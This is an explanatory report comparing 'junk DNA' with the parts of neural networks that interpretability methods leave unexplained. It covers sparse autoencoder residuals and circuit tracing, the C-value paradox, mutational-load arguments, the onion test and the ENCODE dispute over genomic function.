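# Junk DNA and the Unexplained Parts of Neural Networks

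## Genomes, neural networks and what "unexplained" means

About 2% of the human genome, the complete set of DNA in a human cell, encodes protein. Biologists know what some of the other 98% does but have found no function for most of it. Junk DNA is DNA whose sequence does nothing that natural selection maintains. Most population geneticists think most of the human genome is junk. Other biologists disagree, and Quanta Magazine's *The Complex Truth About 'Junk DNA'* (2021) called the question "hotly debated".

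Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Current tools can describe only part of what a language model computes, so neural networks, like genomes, have an unexplained remainder. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of a small language model with a more readable substitute. On a sample of prompts that excluded the easy ones, the modified model picked the same next word as the original about half the time.

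The unexplained part of a neural network could be doing important work that researchers can't yet see, or it could be left over from training and have no effect. Which of these is true matters to people who inspect models for dangerous behaviour, because an inspector who can read only part of a model has to assume something about the rest.

### The genome

DNA is a long molecule shaped like a twisted ladder. Each rung is a base pair, either adenine joined to thymine or cytosine joined to guanine. The order of the bases carries information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs.

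A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, a related molecule, in a step called transcription. If the gene is protein-coding, the cell then uses the RNA as instructions for assembling a protein. The human genome has 19,871 protein-coding genes, according to *The average individual genome* (Wright, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026). The coding stretches of these genes total roughly 34 million base pairs, about 1.2% of the genome. The familiar figure of "about 2%", which also appears in *Non-Coding DNA* (2026), from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, rounds this up generously.

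Everything else is non-coding DNA, which is not all junk. More than 42,000 human genes make RNA that the cell never turns into protein, and some of those RNA molecules do essential work. Other non-coding stretches are sites where proteins bind to increase or decrease a nearby gene's activity. Telomeres, the repetitive sequences at the tips of chromosomes, protect the ends from wear.

About half of the genome consists of transposons and their remains. Transposons are sequences that can move or copy themselves to new places in the DNA. Introns are sequences inside genes that the cell transcribes into RNA, most of which it then cuts out. Pseudogenes are mostly broken copies of genes that once worked. So biologists can often say what a piece of non-coding DNA is and where it came from, but they lack evidence that it does anything for the organism. This is a narrower kind of ignorance than not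 knowing what the DNA is.

A mutation is a change in the DNA sequence, such as one base pair swapped for another. Mutations in eggs and sperm can pass to children, and Wright and colleagues estimate that each person has about 63 new ones. If those 63 were spread evenly across the genome, fewer than one on average would fall in coding sequence.

Through natural selection, mutations that leave their carriers with fewer offspring tend to become rarer over the generations, and those that leave them with more tend to spread. Selection therefore acts only on differences that affect reproduction. If scrambling a stretch of DNA would not change anyone's number of descendants, selection cannot preserve its sequence, and mutations accumulate there. The definition of junk is based on what selection maintains, regardless of what else the DNA may be doing in the cell.

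### A language model

A neural network is a very long calculation governed by numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them or more. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the network runs. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes for a particular input, so they change with the text. Weights and activations loosely resemble a cell's DNA sequence, which stays nearly constant, and the set of genes in use, which varies between tissues and from hour to hour.

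Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of that token. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so after ten layers the stream equals the starting list plus everything those layers have added. At the end, the network converts this sum into a probability for every possible next token.

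Two kinds of component add most of the information to the tokens' streams. One is the attention head, which carries information from one token's stream to another's. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". An attention head at the second "Aunt" copies forward the token that followed the first, and the model predicts "Sally".

A neuron is a single hidden unit in a feed-forward (MLP) layer, the other main part of each transformer layer. It works on one token at a time, computing one number, its activation *a*, from the residual stream. Its whole contribution is to add *a***v** to the stream, where **v** is a fixed vector (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). The direction of **v** doesn't change after training, but the amount added varies with *a* and is almost nothing when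 *a* is close to zero.

Loss measures how far off the model's predictions are. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that token, and one that gave it a quarter scores 1.39. Training gradually adjusts the parameters to lower the average. Researchers also use loss to judge how much a part of the model matters, by switching that part off and measuring how much the loss rises. Because loss is an average, switching off a part that matters a great deal on very few inputs can barely raise it.

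### What a sparse autoencoder leaves over

Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A common explanation was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it must spread each concept across many of them. If that is right, studying neurons one at a time will explain little, and researchers need a way to separate the concepts.

The sparse autoencoder became a standard tool for this. It is a second network, and researchers train it to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features that, with luck, a person can read. Take a list **x** of activations from one point in a language model. The autoencoder computes a strength *z*ᵢ for each feature in a large dictionary, often with many more features than **x** has numbers, and nearly all the strengths come out as zero. Each feature has its own fixed direction **d**ᵢ. Leaving aside a constant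 offset, the reconstruction is

**x̂** = *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

and training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|).

The squared term penalises a bad copy. The other term penalises the use of many features at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the *K* largest strengths on each input. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, also describes this option. A researcher then looks at the passages on which a feature is strong and tries to name the feature. For example, the passages might all be legal citations.

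The copy is never perfect. The difference **x** − **x̂** is the part of the activations that the features fail to capture. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls it dark matter, a term from astronomy. It is one example of an unexplained remainder, which is any part of a network's activations or parameters that a given method does not account for. The labels people give to features also leave something unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues, who used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, found that their labels were typically much too coarse to account for exactly when and how strongly a feature was active. Their method also does not explain why each attention head draws on particular earlier tokens. In the Aunt Sally case, it shows that attention carried "Sally" forward from earlier in the text, but not why it carried that word.

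How much of a network remains unexplained depends heavily on the method. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata rejects the smearing explanation and reads neurons directly, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In preliminary audits of one open model, he judged that only about 2–4% of the poles were not yet understood. That figure can't be compared directly with the 50% match in *Circuit Tracing*, because the two concern different models and measure different things. Still, they make it hard to treat the unexplained share of a network as a fixed property, like its number of layers.

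The unexplained part is not about to disappear, either. For a long time, the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team was to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks. Jack Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team has shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety now or within about 18 months. Inspectors will therefore have to reason about parts of models that they cannot read.

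### Unexplained, inactive, dispensable, inert

Saying that part of a genome or a network "does nothing" can mean four different things, and people arguing about junk tend to switch between them.

A part is unexplained when nobody, and no method in use, can account for what it does. The word describes the state of the investigation. *Circuit Tracing* gives a clear example of an unexplained part that matters. Its method produces a diagram of which features influenced which on a given prompt, with "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to capture. These nodes have no readable meaning and no visible cause, yet they feed into the labeled features. In one case, the model refused a prompt that used garbled spelling to request malware. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. It most likely came through the error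 nodes.

An inactive part is one that is off on a particular occasion, such as a neuron or feature with an activation at or near zero, or a gene that a cell is not transcribing. Ameisen and colleagues describe features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that represent being unable to answer. When a question concerns someone the model has information about, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the model answers. They become active when the question uses the made-up name Michael Batkin. A researcher who looked only at the Jordan question would find these features inactive and might rule them out, although their inactivity is part of the reason the model answers.

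A part is dispensable if removing it causes no measured harm under the conditions tested. A car without its spare tyre will perform just as well through a year without punctures, but that year doesn't test what happens when a tyre goes flat. Similarly, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations tested raised loss by 2.9%. This result applies only to loss on the text used in the test.

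Calling a part inert is the strong claim, because it means the part has no effect on behaviour under any input that matters. For a deployed model, these inputs include rare ones and ones designed to cause trouble. An inert part is always dispensable, since a part that has no effect anywhere has none in the test, but a dispensable part may not be inert, as the tyre shows. An inert part can still be active. For example, a neuron can fire strongly and add its vector to the residual stream in a direction that has no effect on any later layer or on the output. An inert part can also be explained, since a biologist may know exactly which gene a dead pseudogene came from and which mutations broke it.

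DNA can be junk even if it has an effect. For example, a transposon can break a working gene by jumping into it, but the transposon can still be junk if selection does not maintain its sequence for any function.

Investigators can directly observe that a part is unexplained, inactive on some input or dispensable in some test, but they can only infer that it is inert, because nobody can try every input.

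### Two inferences

This report examines the inference that part of a genome or neural network does nothing because we cannot say what it does. The opposite inference is that a part must do something because it is active.

Both have some use as rules of thumb. How much a failed search reveals depends on how good the search was. Suppose that half of the parts in a system have a job, and that a method finds 90% of the jobs and never assigns a job to a part that has none. If the method finds no job for a part, there is still about a 9% chance that the part has one. If the method finds only half of the jobs, the chance is 33%. These figures assume that the missed jobs are a random selection, which is optimistic. Ameisen and colleagues expect their tool to do worst on text unlike what it was trained on, such as the garbled malware request, and an inspector may care most about that kind of text.

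Activity alone doesn't show that a part has a function, because parts without one are often active too. An untrained network with random weights still computes activations on every input, and cells transcribe some DNA for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. Many biologists raised this objection in 2012, when the ENCODE project announced that about 80% of the human genome was biochemically active and might therefore be functional. The two sides were partly using different concepts of function.

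A related mistake is to generalize from some non-coding DNA to all of it. *Non-coding DNA*, a training page from the British health service's NHS Genomics Education Programme, states that the other 98% of the genome "is not junk and has a function", and gives the example that areas within it play a role in gene expression. The example is correct, but it is very little evidence about the remaining billions of base pairs. *What is noncoding DNA?*, a MedlinePlus page from the US National Library of Medicine, makes a claim that the evidence supports, that "at least some" non-coding DNA is integral to how cells work, though biologists disagree about how much.

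## The C-value paradox and the original case for junk DNA

By 1970 biologists knew roughly how much DNA many species have and how often genes mutate, and they knew that much of the DNA is repetitive. The idea of junk DNA arose because these measurements didn't fit a genome that consists mostly of genes.

### Genome sizes

In 1948 Roger and Colette Vendrely reported that the amount of DNA in a cell nucleus is remarkably constant within an animal species. They took this as evidence that genes consist of DNA rather than protein, which was still an open question. Two years later Hewson Swift introduced the term C-value, with C for "constant". The C-value is the amount of DNA in a single (haploid) set of an organism's chromosomes. A human egg or sperm has one set, and most other human cells have two.

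The constancy holds only within a species. In 1951 Alfred Mirsky and Hans Ris reported that the cells of *Amphiuma*, an eel-like salamander, contain about 70 times as much DNA as a chicken's. This makes no sense if genes consist of DNA and more complicated animals need more genes. The molecular biologist C. A. Thomas named the problem the C-value paradox in 1971.

Later measurements confirmed the mismatch. The onion's C-value is about 16 billion base pairs, roughly five times the human figure. Palazzo and Gregory (2014) report in *The Case for Junk DNA* that the more than 200 salamander genomes in their data are all between four and 35 times the size of the human genome. The lungfish has the largest genome of any vertebrate, but published figures range from 17 to 60 times the human amount, partly because several species are called lungfish. The Japanese pufferfish has only an eighth as much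 DNA as a human but roughly the same number of protein-coding genes.

Genome size can also differ a lot between close relatives. The red vizcacha rat, a desert rodent from Argentina, has about twice as much DNA as the mountain vizcacha rat. In *Allium*, the genus of onions and garlic, the largest genomes are more than four times the size of the smallest. Palazzo and Gregory note that the duplication of whole sets of chromosomes, which sometimes adds DNA to plant genomes, doesn't explain this range.

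Most of the DNA in a large genome isn't genes, which resolves the paradox as Thomas stated it. Genome size is therefore a poor guide to the number of genes, much as parameter count is an imperfect guide to what a language model can do. Biologists had found in the late 1960s that much of the DNA in large genomes consists of repeated sequences, and species differ greatly in how many repeats they have.

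Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, give three possible explanations for the lungfish's extra DNA. The lungfish could be far more complicated than a human, which hardly anyone believes. Most of its DNA could be unnecessary. Or it could use DNA very inefficiently, needing many base pairs to do what a human does with a few. If most lungfish DNA is unnecessary, it is hard to be confident that all of ours is needed.

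### King, Jukes and Ohno

Jack King and Thomas Jukes argued in 1969 that mammals have a great deal of "superfluous DNA". Their paper, which Sandwalk's *Non-Darwinian Evolution in 1969* (2013) quotes at length, drew on the neutral theory that Motoo Kimura had proposed the year before. Kimura held that most changes that build up in proteins over evolution are neither helpful nor harmful and spread through a population by chance. In theory, neutral changes build up as fast as neutral mutations arise, so King and Jukes could estimate a mutation rate by comparing the proteins of different species.

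King and Jukes first supposed that all the DNA in a human egg or sperm, which they put at 4 billion base pairs, encoded protein. At the average rate of change in the proteins they compared, each egg or sperm would then carry about 60 new neutral changes to amino acids, the units that make up a protein. But about 4% of single-base changes create a stop signal that cuts the protein short, so about three new stop signals would accompany the 60 amino-acid changes. Most of these stop signals would disable a gene, and King and Jukes concluded that no organism could survive such a rate. Most mammalian DNA therefore couldn't be protein-coding genes.

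They thought there could not be many more than 40,000 genes. At 1,000 base pairs each, 40,000 genes would take up 1% of the genome, which is close to the 1.2% that sequencing later gave. The agreement is partly luck, since humans have half that many genes and the average coding sequence is about 1.7 times as long.

King and Jukes also cited the roughly 30% of mammalian DNA that consisted of highly repetitive sequences with no known function, and they considered the range of vertebrate genome sizes "perhaps the most compelling argument." They knew that a substantial share of mammalian DNA could pair with messenger RNA, which suggested that cells transcribed it. They discussed what this might mean but kept their conclusion.

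Susumu Ohno, a geneticist who studied gene duplication, made the term "junk DNA" famous. Gallagher's *Junk Worth Keeping* traces it to a talk Ohno gave on June 30, 1972, although other biologists had already used it informally. Ohno pointed out that the human genome is about 750 times as large as that of the bacterium *E. coli*. If the number of genes grew in proportion, humans would have about 3 million. He argued that harmful mutations ruled this out and limited us to around 100,000 working genes.

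King and Jukes gave figures that show roughly where such a limit comes from. They put the chance that a new mutation disables a given gene at between one in a million and one in 100,000 per generation. At the higher rate, an egg or sperm with 100,000 genes would have one newly disabled gene on average, and one with 3 million genes would have 30.

Ohno also proposed a source for the rest of the DNA. When a mutation duplicates a gene, the organism can usually get by with one working copy, so selection no longer protects the other. The spare copy occasionally acquires a useful new role, but more often a mutation breaks it and it becomes a pseudogene. Ohno described the genome as "filled with the remains of extinct genes" and estimated that as much as 90% of it had no function, according to Palazzo and Kejiou's *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022).

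Ohno was right that dead genes are common but wrong about how much of the genome they make up. Palazzo and Gregory cite estimates of 12,600 to 19,700 human pseudogenes. If each were as long as the average coding sequence, 19,700 of them would take up about 1% of the genome. Many are longer, but they still can't account for most of the junk, and transposons account for far more of it.

### Selfish DNA

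Many biologists expected natural selection to get rid of useless DNA, since copying it takes energy. In 1980, two papers in the same issue of *Nature* explained how it could spread anyway: Doolittle and Sapienza's *Selfish genes, the phenotype paradigm and genome evolution* and Orgel and Crick's *Selfish DNA*.

Natural selection is usually thought of as acting on organisms, but it can also act on DNA sequences within a genome, because some replicate better than others. A transposon that inserts new copies of itself becomes more common even if it does nothing for the organism, as long as it doesn't do too much damage. Orgel and Crick compared it to a parasite that isn't very harmful. They defined selfish DNA as DNA that spreads by forming additional copies of itself within the genome and makes no specific contribution to the organism's traits.

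They also estimated how much such DNA reduces an organism's fitness, meaning its expected number of surviving offspring. If the reduction is proportional to the amount of DNA added, 1,000 extra base pairs in a genome of a billion would lower fitness by one part in a million. Selection would take well over a million generations to eliminate a sequence with so small an effect.

Selection may never eliminate the extra DNA from a small population. Under Kimura's theory, a mutation behaves as if it were neutral when its effect on fitness is smaller than 1/*N*ₑ, where *N*ₑ is the effective population size. This is roughly the number of individuals that breed, and it is usually much lower than the total population. Palazzo and Kejiou give about 10,000 for humans, so the threshold is one part in 10,000. The 1,000 extra base pairs reduce fitness by a hundredth of that. Bacteria have much larger populations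 and very little junk, as this account predicts.

Orgel and Crick thought there was a limit to how much selfish DNA could accumulate. They expected that once there was as much selfish DNA as useful DNA, the total burden on the organism would become significant, and selection against organisms with too much of it would balance the spread of new copies.

They wrote that the evidence "suggests, but does not prove" that much of the DNA in higher organisms is little better than junk. They expected organisms to put some selfish sequences to use, most likely as switches that control genes. But copies land more or less at random, so most would be where they could do nothing useful. They thought it would be "folly" to "hunt obsessively" for a function in DNA that has none.

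The prediction has held up well so far. Biologists have found many transposons that help control genes, but Palazzo and Gregory report evidence of a function for only a tiny minority of all transposons.

### What Ohno and his allies meant by junk

Ohno and his allies did not dismiss all non-coding DNA as junk, although news stories and even journal articles often state that scientists once did. Palazzo and Kejiou point out that biologists have known about functional non-coding DNA since the 1960s. Orgel and Crick wrote that some of the extra DNA "certainly must be" needed for gene control. Doolittle, writing with Brunet, recalls that "junk" loosely meant DNA that neither encodes protein nor helps regulate the DNA that does.

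Some early commentators called the idea of junk DNA "repugnant", and biologists kept suggesting possible functions for each new type of non-coding sequence they discovered.

In December 1980 Orgel, Crick and Sapienza published a follow-up, also titled *Selfish DNA*, partly to clarify what they meant. They placed DNA sequences on a scale. At one end, changing any single base almost always has a considerable effect on the organism. At the other, deleting or extensively altering the sequence has a negligible effect, and such sequences "could reasonably be called junk". They thought most people would agree, after discussion, that genomes contain useful, parasitic and dead DNA, and that the real disagreement was about how much of each there is.

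Deleting a sequence and altering it are different tests, though. Orgel and Crick had described two similar species of *Xenopus* frog that can produce live hybrids even though much of their DNA has diverged in sequence. The researchers who studied the frogs concluded that the exact sequence of much of this DNA didn't matter, but warned that the DNA could still have a function, such as acting as a spacer. The definition of junk concerns only the sequence, so such a spacer counts as junk even if removing it would do harm.

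### The load calculation

Ohno's argument for a limit on the number of genes extends to any DNA whose sequence matters. The biochemist Laurence Moran calls the general argument "positive evidence for junk DNA" (Sandwalk, 2017). It concerns mutational load, the loss of fitness that harmful mutations cause in a population.

Let *M* be the number of new mutations per birth, *f* the fraction of the genome that is functional, and *d* the share of mutations in functional DNA that are harmful. If mutations fall evenly across the genome, the average number of new harmful mutations per child is

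*U* = *M* × *f* × *d*.

The population's mean fitness is then *e*⁻ᵁ times the fitness of a person with no harmful mutations. The number of new harmful mutations per child varies by chance around an average of *U*, and a fraction *e*⁻ᵁ of children get none. Only that fraction of the children born to people without harmful mutations can replace their parents in that group. For the group to keep its share of the population, its members must therefore have *e*ᵁ times as many surviving children as the average person. This reasoning is exact for asexual organisms. The formula also holds for sexual ones if each mutation's effect is independent of the others.

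The formula does not include the severity of the mutations because mild and severe mutations do the same total damage. Selection removes a severe mutation quickly, while a mild one persists and affects many people slightly.

If a child without harmful mutations is certain to survive and reproduce, an average child's chance of doing so is *e*⁻ᵁ, and a couple needs 2*e*ᵁ children to replace itself. *M* is about 70, according to *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology*.

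*An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Graur, 2017) estimates *d* from protein-coding sequences. About 4% of mutations in these sequences cut the protein short, and Graur counts them all as harmful. About 24% don't change the protein, and he counts them as harmless. The rest swap one amino acid for another, and experiments suggest that about half of those do harm, so *d* is about 0.4. Counting only the mutations that cut the protein short as harmful gives 0.04, and counting every mutation that changes the protein gives 0.76.

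| Harmful share *d* | Children per couple if *f* = 0.1 | Children per couple if *f* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.6 (*U* = 0.28) | 19 (*U* = 2.24) |
| 0.40 | 33 (*U* = 2.8) | 11 billion (*U* = 22.4) |
| 0.76 | 410 (*U* = 5.3) | 6 billion billion (*U* = 42.6) |

With the best estimate of *d*, the calculation requires 11 billion children per couple if 80% of the genome is functional, and 33 if only 10% is. By Graur's figures, couples have historically needed between about 2.1 and 3.5 children to keep the population steady. The calculation therefore rules out 10% as well as 80%, even though 10% is close to what comparisons between species suggest and to what most defenders of junk DNA accept. This makes the 11 billion figure a less decisive case against an 80% functional genome than it looks.

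Graur's conclusion that at most 15% of the genome is functional depends on the lowest value of *d*, 0.04. He calculated that a *d* above 0.2 would mean that less than 2% of the genome is functional, which he called "clearly false", and he inferred that *d* must be very small. But one could equally infer that the formula exaggerates the load. An independent estimate of *U* for humans is 2.2, which under the formula would require 18 children per couple, but human populations have grown with far fewer.

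Graur's arithmetic is also disputed. At *d* = 0.04 and *f* = 0.8, he gets 102 children per couple, where the table has 19. Most of the difference arises because his formula counts each functional site twice. In *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) consider this an error. Correcting it would roughly double his limit, to about 30%.

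The load would be lower if harmful mutations compounded, so that a person's tenth did more damage than the first, because selection would then remove several at a time. Graur found little evidence for this in humans. He cites a study that tested more than 24 million pairs of sites in the genomes of about 16,000 African Americans and found one suspected case of mutations interacting.

Galeota-Sprung and colleagues object that the formula compares everyone with a person who has no harmful mutations, and no such person has ever lived or ever will. Suppose that 5% of the genome is functional and that a harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1% in someone with two copies and by 0.5% in someone with one. The average person then carries about 320 harmful mutations, and the chance of having none is *e*⁻³²⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³⁹.

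They instead compare the average person with the fittest person likely to exist. The number of harmful mutations varies from person to person with a standard deviation of √320, or about 18. In a population of a billion, the person with the fewest would have roughly 230, about five standard deviations below the average. Each mutation lowers fitness by half a percent, so with 90 fewer mutations this person would be about 1.56 times as fit as the average. The imaginary person with no harmful mutations would be 4.95 times as fit.

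In general, the fittest person's advantage is *e* raised to the power 5√(*nus*), where *n* is the number of functional sites, *u* is the rate of harmful mutation per site and *s* is the loss of fitness from carrying two copies of a mutation. If *s* is 1%, the advantage is about 1.9 when *f* = 0.1 and about 6 when *f* = 0.8. The average person in a stable population has two surviving children, so a fitness of 6 means about 12 surviving children. Some people do have that many, and in this model only about one person in a billion would need to.

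The answers are so far apart partly because the calculations treat survival differently. The figure of 11 billion children assumes that each child's chance of survival depends only on its own genes. If people instead compete for limited food or partners, their success depends on how they compare with their rivals, so a burden that everyone shares almost equally makes little difference to who has children.

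I̶n the revised calculation the limit depends heavily on *s*, which geneticists know only roughly.

At an *s* of 10%, the same formula gives the fittest person an advantage of nearly 290 when *f* = 0.8, so the limit applies again. The load argument therefore works best as King, Jukes and Ohno made it, about mutations severe enough to disable a gene. It shows that most of the genome can't consist of sequences in which a typical mutation does that much harm. It is much weaker against the idea that most of the genome has functions that a typical mutation harms only slightly.

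Galeota-Sprung and colleagues take no position on the true value of *f*. They find many criticisms of the 80% figure well founded, and they note that *f* may be low, as comparisons between species suggest.

### The onion test

In 2007, T. Ryan Gregory, a biologist who studies genome size, devised a test based on the C-value paradox. He argued that anyone who proposes a function for all or most non-coding DNA should be able to explain why an onion needs about five times as much of it as a human does.

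One proposal is that extra DNA protects genes by absorbing mutations that would otherwise hit them. But most mutations arise at a certain rate per base pair, so adding DNA adds mutations rather than drawing them away from genes. It also isn't obvious why an onion would need five times as much protection as a person, or why some of its close relatives would need much less than others. The same question applies to proposals that all non-coding DNA regulates genes or maintains the structure of chromosomes. Any theory that says every species needs similar amounts of bulk DNA for the same job fails the test.

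A theory in which some species need more DNA than others has a better chance of explaining the variation in genome size. Cells with more DNA tend to be larger and to divide more slowly. Thomas Cavalier-Smith proposed that large cells need the extra DNA because it enlarges the nucleus, which leaves more room for the pores through which messenger RNA exits. Orgel and colleagues replied that large cells might allow DNA to accumulate without needing it.

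Gregory makes a similar point in a comment on Sandwalk. Birds may have small genomes because large cells would be bad for their metabolism, while amphibians tolerate large cells and so accumulate more DNA. In that case genome size affects the organism, but the amphibian's extra DNA still has no function. To pass the onion test, a supporter of Cavalier-Smith's theory would have to show that onions benefit from their extra DNA rather than merely tolerate it.

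The onion test can't establish that the human genome is mostly junk. An onion could be full of junk while humans have exactly the DNA they need, a possibility that Doolittle and Brunet call a "Goldilocks genome". They find this hard to believe because the pufferfish manages with an eighth as much DNA, and such comparisons do make a human exception unlikely.

Neither the onion test nor the load calculation shows whether a particular stretch of DNA has a function, because both concern total amounts of DNA. Even if 90% of the human genome is junk, a given transposon may be among the few that control a nearby gene. To find out, a biologist has to study that transposon.

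## ENCODE and the dispute over how much of the genome is functional

For decades biologists studied non-coding DNA a few stretches at a time. In 2003 the US National Human Genome Research Institute launched ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, to survey all of it. The consortium began with 1% of the genome and published its first results for the whole genome in September 2012. It reported biochemical activity in 80.4% of human DNA, and newspapers announced that the idea of junk DNA had been disproved.

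### What ENCODE measured

The consortium's main paper, *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), combined 1,640 datasets from 147 types of human cell. To detect transcription, the researchers collected RNA from cells, sequenced it and matched each piece to the DNA it came from. To detect protein binding, they used antibodies that each stick to one protein. They used the antibody to pull the protein out of the cell along with any DNA attached to it, then sequenced that DNA to find where the protein had bound. They did this for 119 proteins, most of them transcription factors, which bind to short DNA sequences and raise or lower the activity of nearby genes.

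The researchers also studied chromatin, which is DNA together with the proteins that package it. The DNA winds around proteins called histones, to which cells attach small chemical groups called histone marks. Some marks tend to appear at active genes and others at silent DNA. The researchers mapped up to 12 histone marks and variants. They also used an enzyme that cuts DNA where the packaging is loose, since proteins that control genes usually bind there.

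The consortium counted a stretch of DNA as a "functional element" if it encoded a defined product, such as a protein or an RNA, or displayed "a reproducible biochemical signature". A stretch could qualify by showing one kind of activity in one type of cell.

| Evidence in at least one cell type | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| RNA transcribed from the DNA | 62% |
| Histone marks | 56.1% |
| Open chromatin | 15.2% |
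| Transcription-factor binding | 8.1% |
| At least one ENCODE signal of any kind | 80.4% |

Most of the transcribed DNA was inside known genes, largely in introns. Some of the histone marks accompany silenced DNA, so a stretch could qualify as functional because a cell had silenced it. Pooling the cell types also raised the total. By one count, open chromatin covered about 1% of the genome in a typical cell type but 3.9% across the main types combined, because the open regions differ between types.

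The consortium's strictest measure counted only the short sequences where transcription factors appeared to bind DNA, which made up 8.5% of the genome. The consortium acknowledged that some active DNA might make no difference to fitness. It found no genome-wide sign that selection had preserved the newly discovered RNA sequences across mammals.

Little of this caution reached the public. IISc Connect's *Dark Side of the Genome* (2026) recalls headlines such as "Junk DNA is Dead!" The Hindu's *80 % of human genome has an active role or function* (2012) said scientists had considered everything outside the protein-coding genes "at best" junk, but Ohno and his allies never believed this. *Science* ran a news story about ENCODE's "eulogy for junk DNA". Journalists didn't invent the idea, though. Michael Pazin, a program director at the institute that funded ENCODE, said in one of its videos that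 "very little of our genomes are junk."

### Two meanings of "function"

Much of the dispute that followed was about the meaning of "function". Philosophers of biology distinguish two main meanings. A part's selected-effect function is the effect for which natural selection kept it. Its causal-role function is what it currently contributes to some activity of the larger system, whatever its history.

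Huntington's disease illustrates the difference between a causal role and a selected-effect function. In people with the disease, a three-base sequence in one gene repeats too many times, and this damages the brain. Doolittle and Brunet point out that the repeats have a causal role in the disease. But causing Huntington's is not their selected-effect function, because natural selection did not keep them for that effect.

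Because the definition of junk depends on selection, Doolittle and Brunet ask three questions about any stretch of DNA. Does it have a detectable effect? Does that effect currently help the organism survive or reproduce? Does the organism have this DNA because past selection favored that effect? In their view, ENCODE addressed only the first question. Many laboratory experiments also address little more than that, because a researcher who deletes a sequence and sees a change in a cell usually hasn't measured how the change affects the organism's survival or reproduction.

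Some DNA doesn't fit neatly into either category. For example, one gene's product might happen to neutralize a toxin that a second gene later mutates to produce. Deleting the first gene would then be harmful, so selection maintains it, although its carriers never gained anything from the arrangement. Doolittle and Brunet put such genes in a class of their own. Lamm and Veigl, in *A third way to the selected effect/causal role distinction*, object more generally that the ENCODE debate rested on a strong dichotomy between evolutionary and non-evolutionary function. These borderline cases do little to support the 80% figure. If selection now maintains a sequence, it is not junk, and comparisons between species may detect it.

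ENCODE's leaders eventually accepted the distinction as useful in *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle* (2014). They wrote that their catalog contained DNA of both kinds and that genetic differences in both can affect disease. This is a good defense of the catalog, because a doctor who wants to know why a mutation made someone ill needs to know what the DNA does now, and its evolutionary history may not matter. But it doesn't support the claim that the idea of junk DNA was dead, because junk can also cause disease.

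### The critics' case

Objections appeared within weeks. The computational biologist Sean Eddy argued in late 2012 that ENCODE had done nothing to resolve the C-value paradox, and he later proposed running the same tests on random DNA for comparison. In 2013, Dan Graur and five colleagues published the harshest critique, and Doolittle, who had co-written one of the 1980 papers on selfish DNA, published another.

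One objection, which Doolittle and Brunet credit to Graur's group, is that ENCODE inferred function from activities that known functional DNA has, but that other DNA can have too. Working genes are transcribed, but that doesn't mean all transcribed DNA works, just as dogs having legs doesn't mean everything with legs is a dog. The inference is especially risky in a cell, because proteins often bind to the wrong place and transcription often starts by accident.

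How much of an RNA the cell makes also matters when judging whether that RNA is functional. Palazzo and Gregory found in ENCODE's RNA measurements that most RNAs from between genes were present at less than one copy per cell. Cells seem to destroy most of this RNA almost as soon as they make it. About 9,000 places in the genome produce long non-coding RNAs that evolution has conserved, and these places together make up less than 0.4% of the genome.

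The binding figures have a similar problem. ENCODE's 636,336 protein-binding regions cover 231 million base pairs, or 8.1% of the genome, and average about 363 base pairs each. A transcription factor typically recognizes a sequence of about 10 base pairs. Even if every bound protein were doing something useful, most of the DNA in these regions would be counted only because the method can't locate the protein more precisely.

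Doolittle and Brunet also ask what would happen if someone ran ENCODE on a lungfish. They expect a similar fraction of its DNA would be active. If activity implied function, the lungfish would have many times as much functional DNA as a human, which is hard to believe. ENCODE's critics thought the consortium should have addressed this older evidence. In an interview that Sandwalk (2015) quotes, Doolittle complained that the consortium "completely ignored all that history about junk DNA and selfish DNA."

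According to Palazzo and Kejiou, the critics thought ENCODE's results were what one should expect from a messy genome full of junk. If so, the results could not count against junk DNA. An observation favors one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first, and weak activity scattered across the genome is about equally likely whether or not most of the genome is junk.

In *Distinguishing between "function" and "effect" in genome biology*, Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) argued that all structures in the genome have effects but that only some of them should count as having functions. They were suggesting a change of vocabulary, and neither they nor the other critics wanted biologists to stop looking for what DNA does.

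### ENCODE's restatement

In April 2014, Kellis, Wold and other ENCODE scientists published a much more careful account, *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*. They wrote that there is no universal definition of function and compared three ways of looking for it. Geneticists change the DNA and look for a difference in the cell or organism, evolutionary biologists look for signs of selection, and biochemists measure activity. Each method misses some functional DNA. For example, deleting a sequence may have no visible effect because another sequence does the same job.

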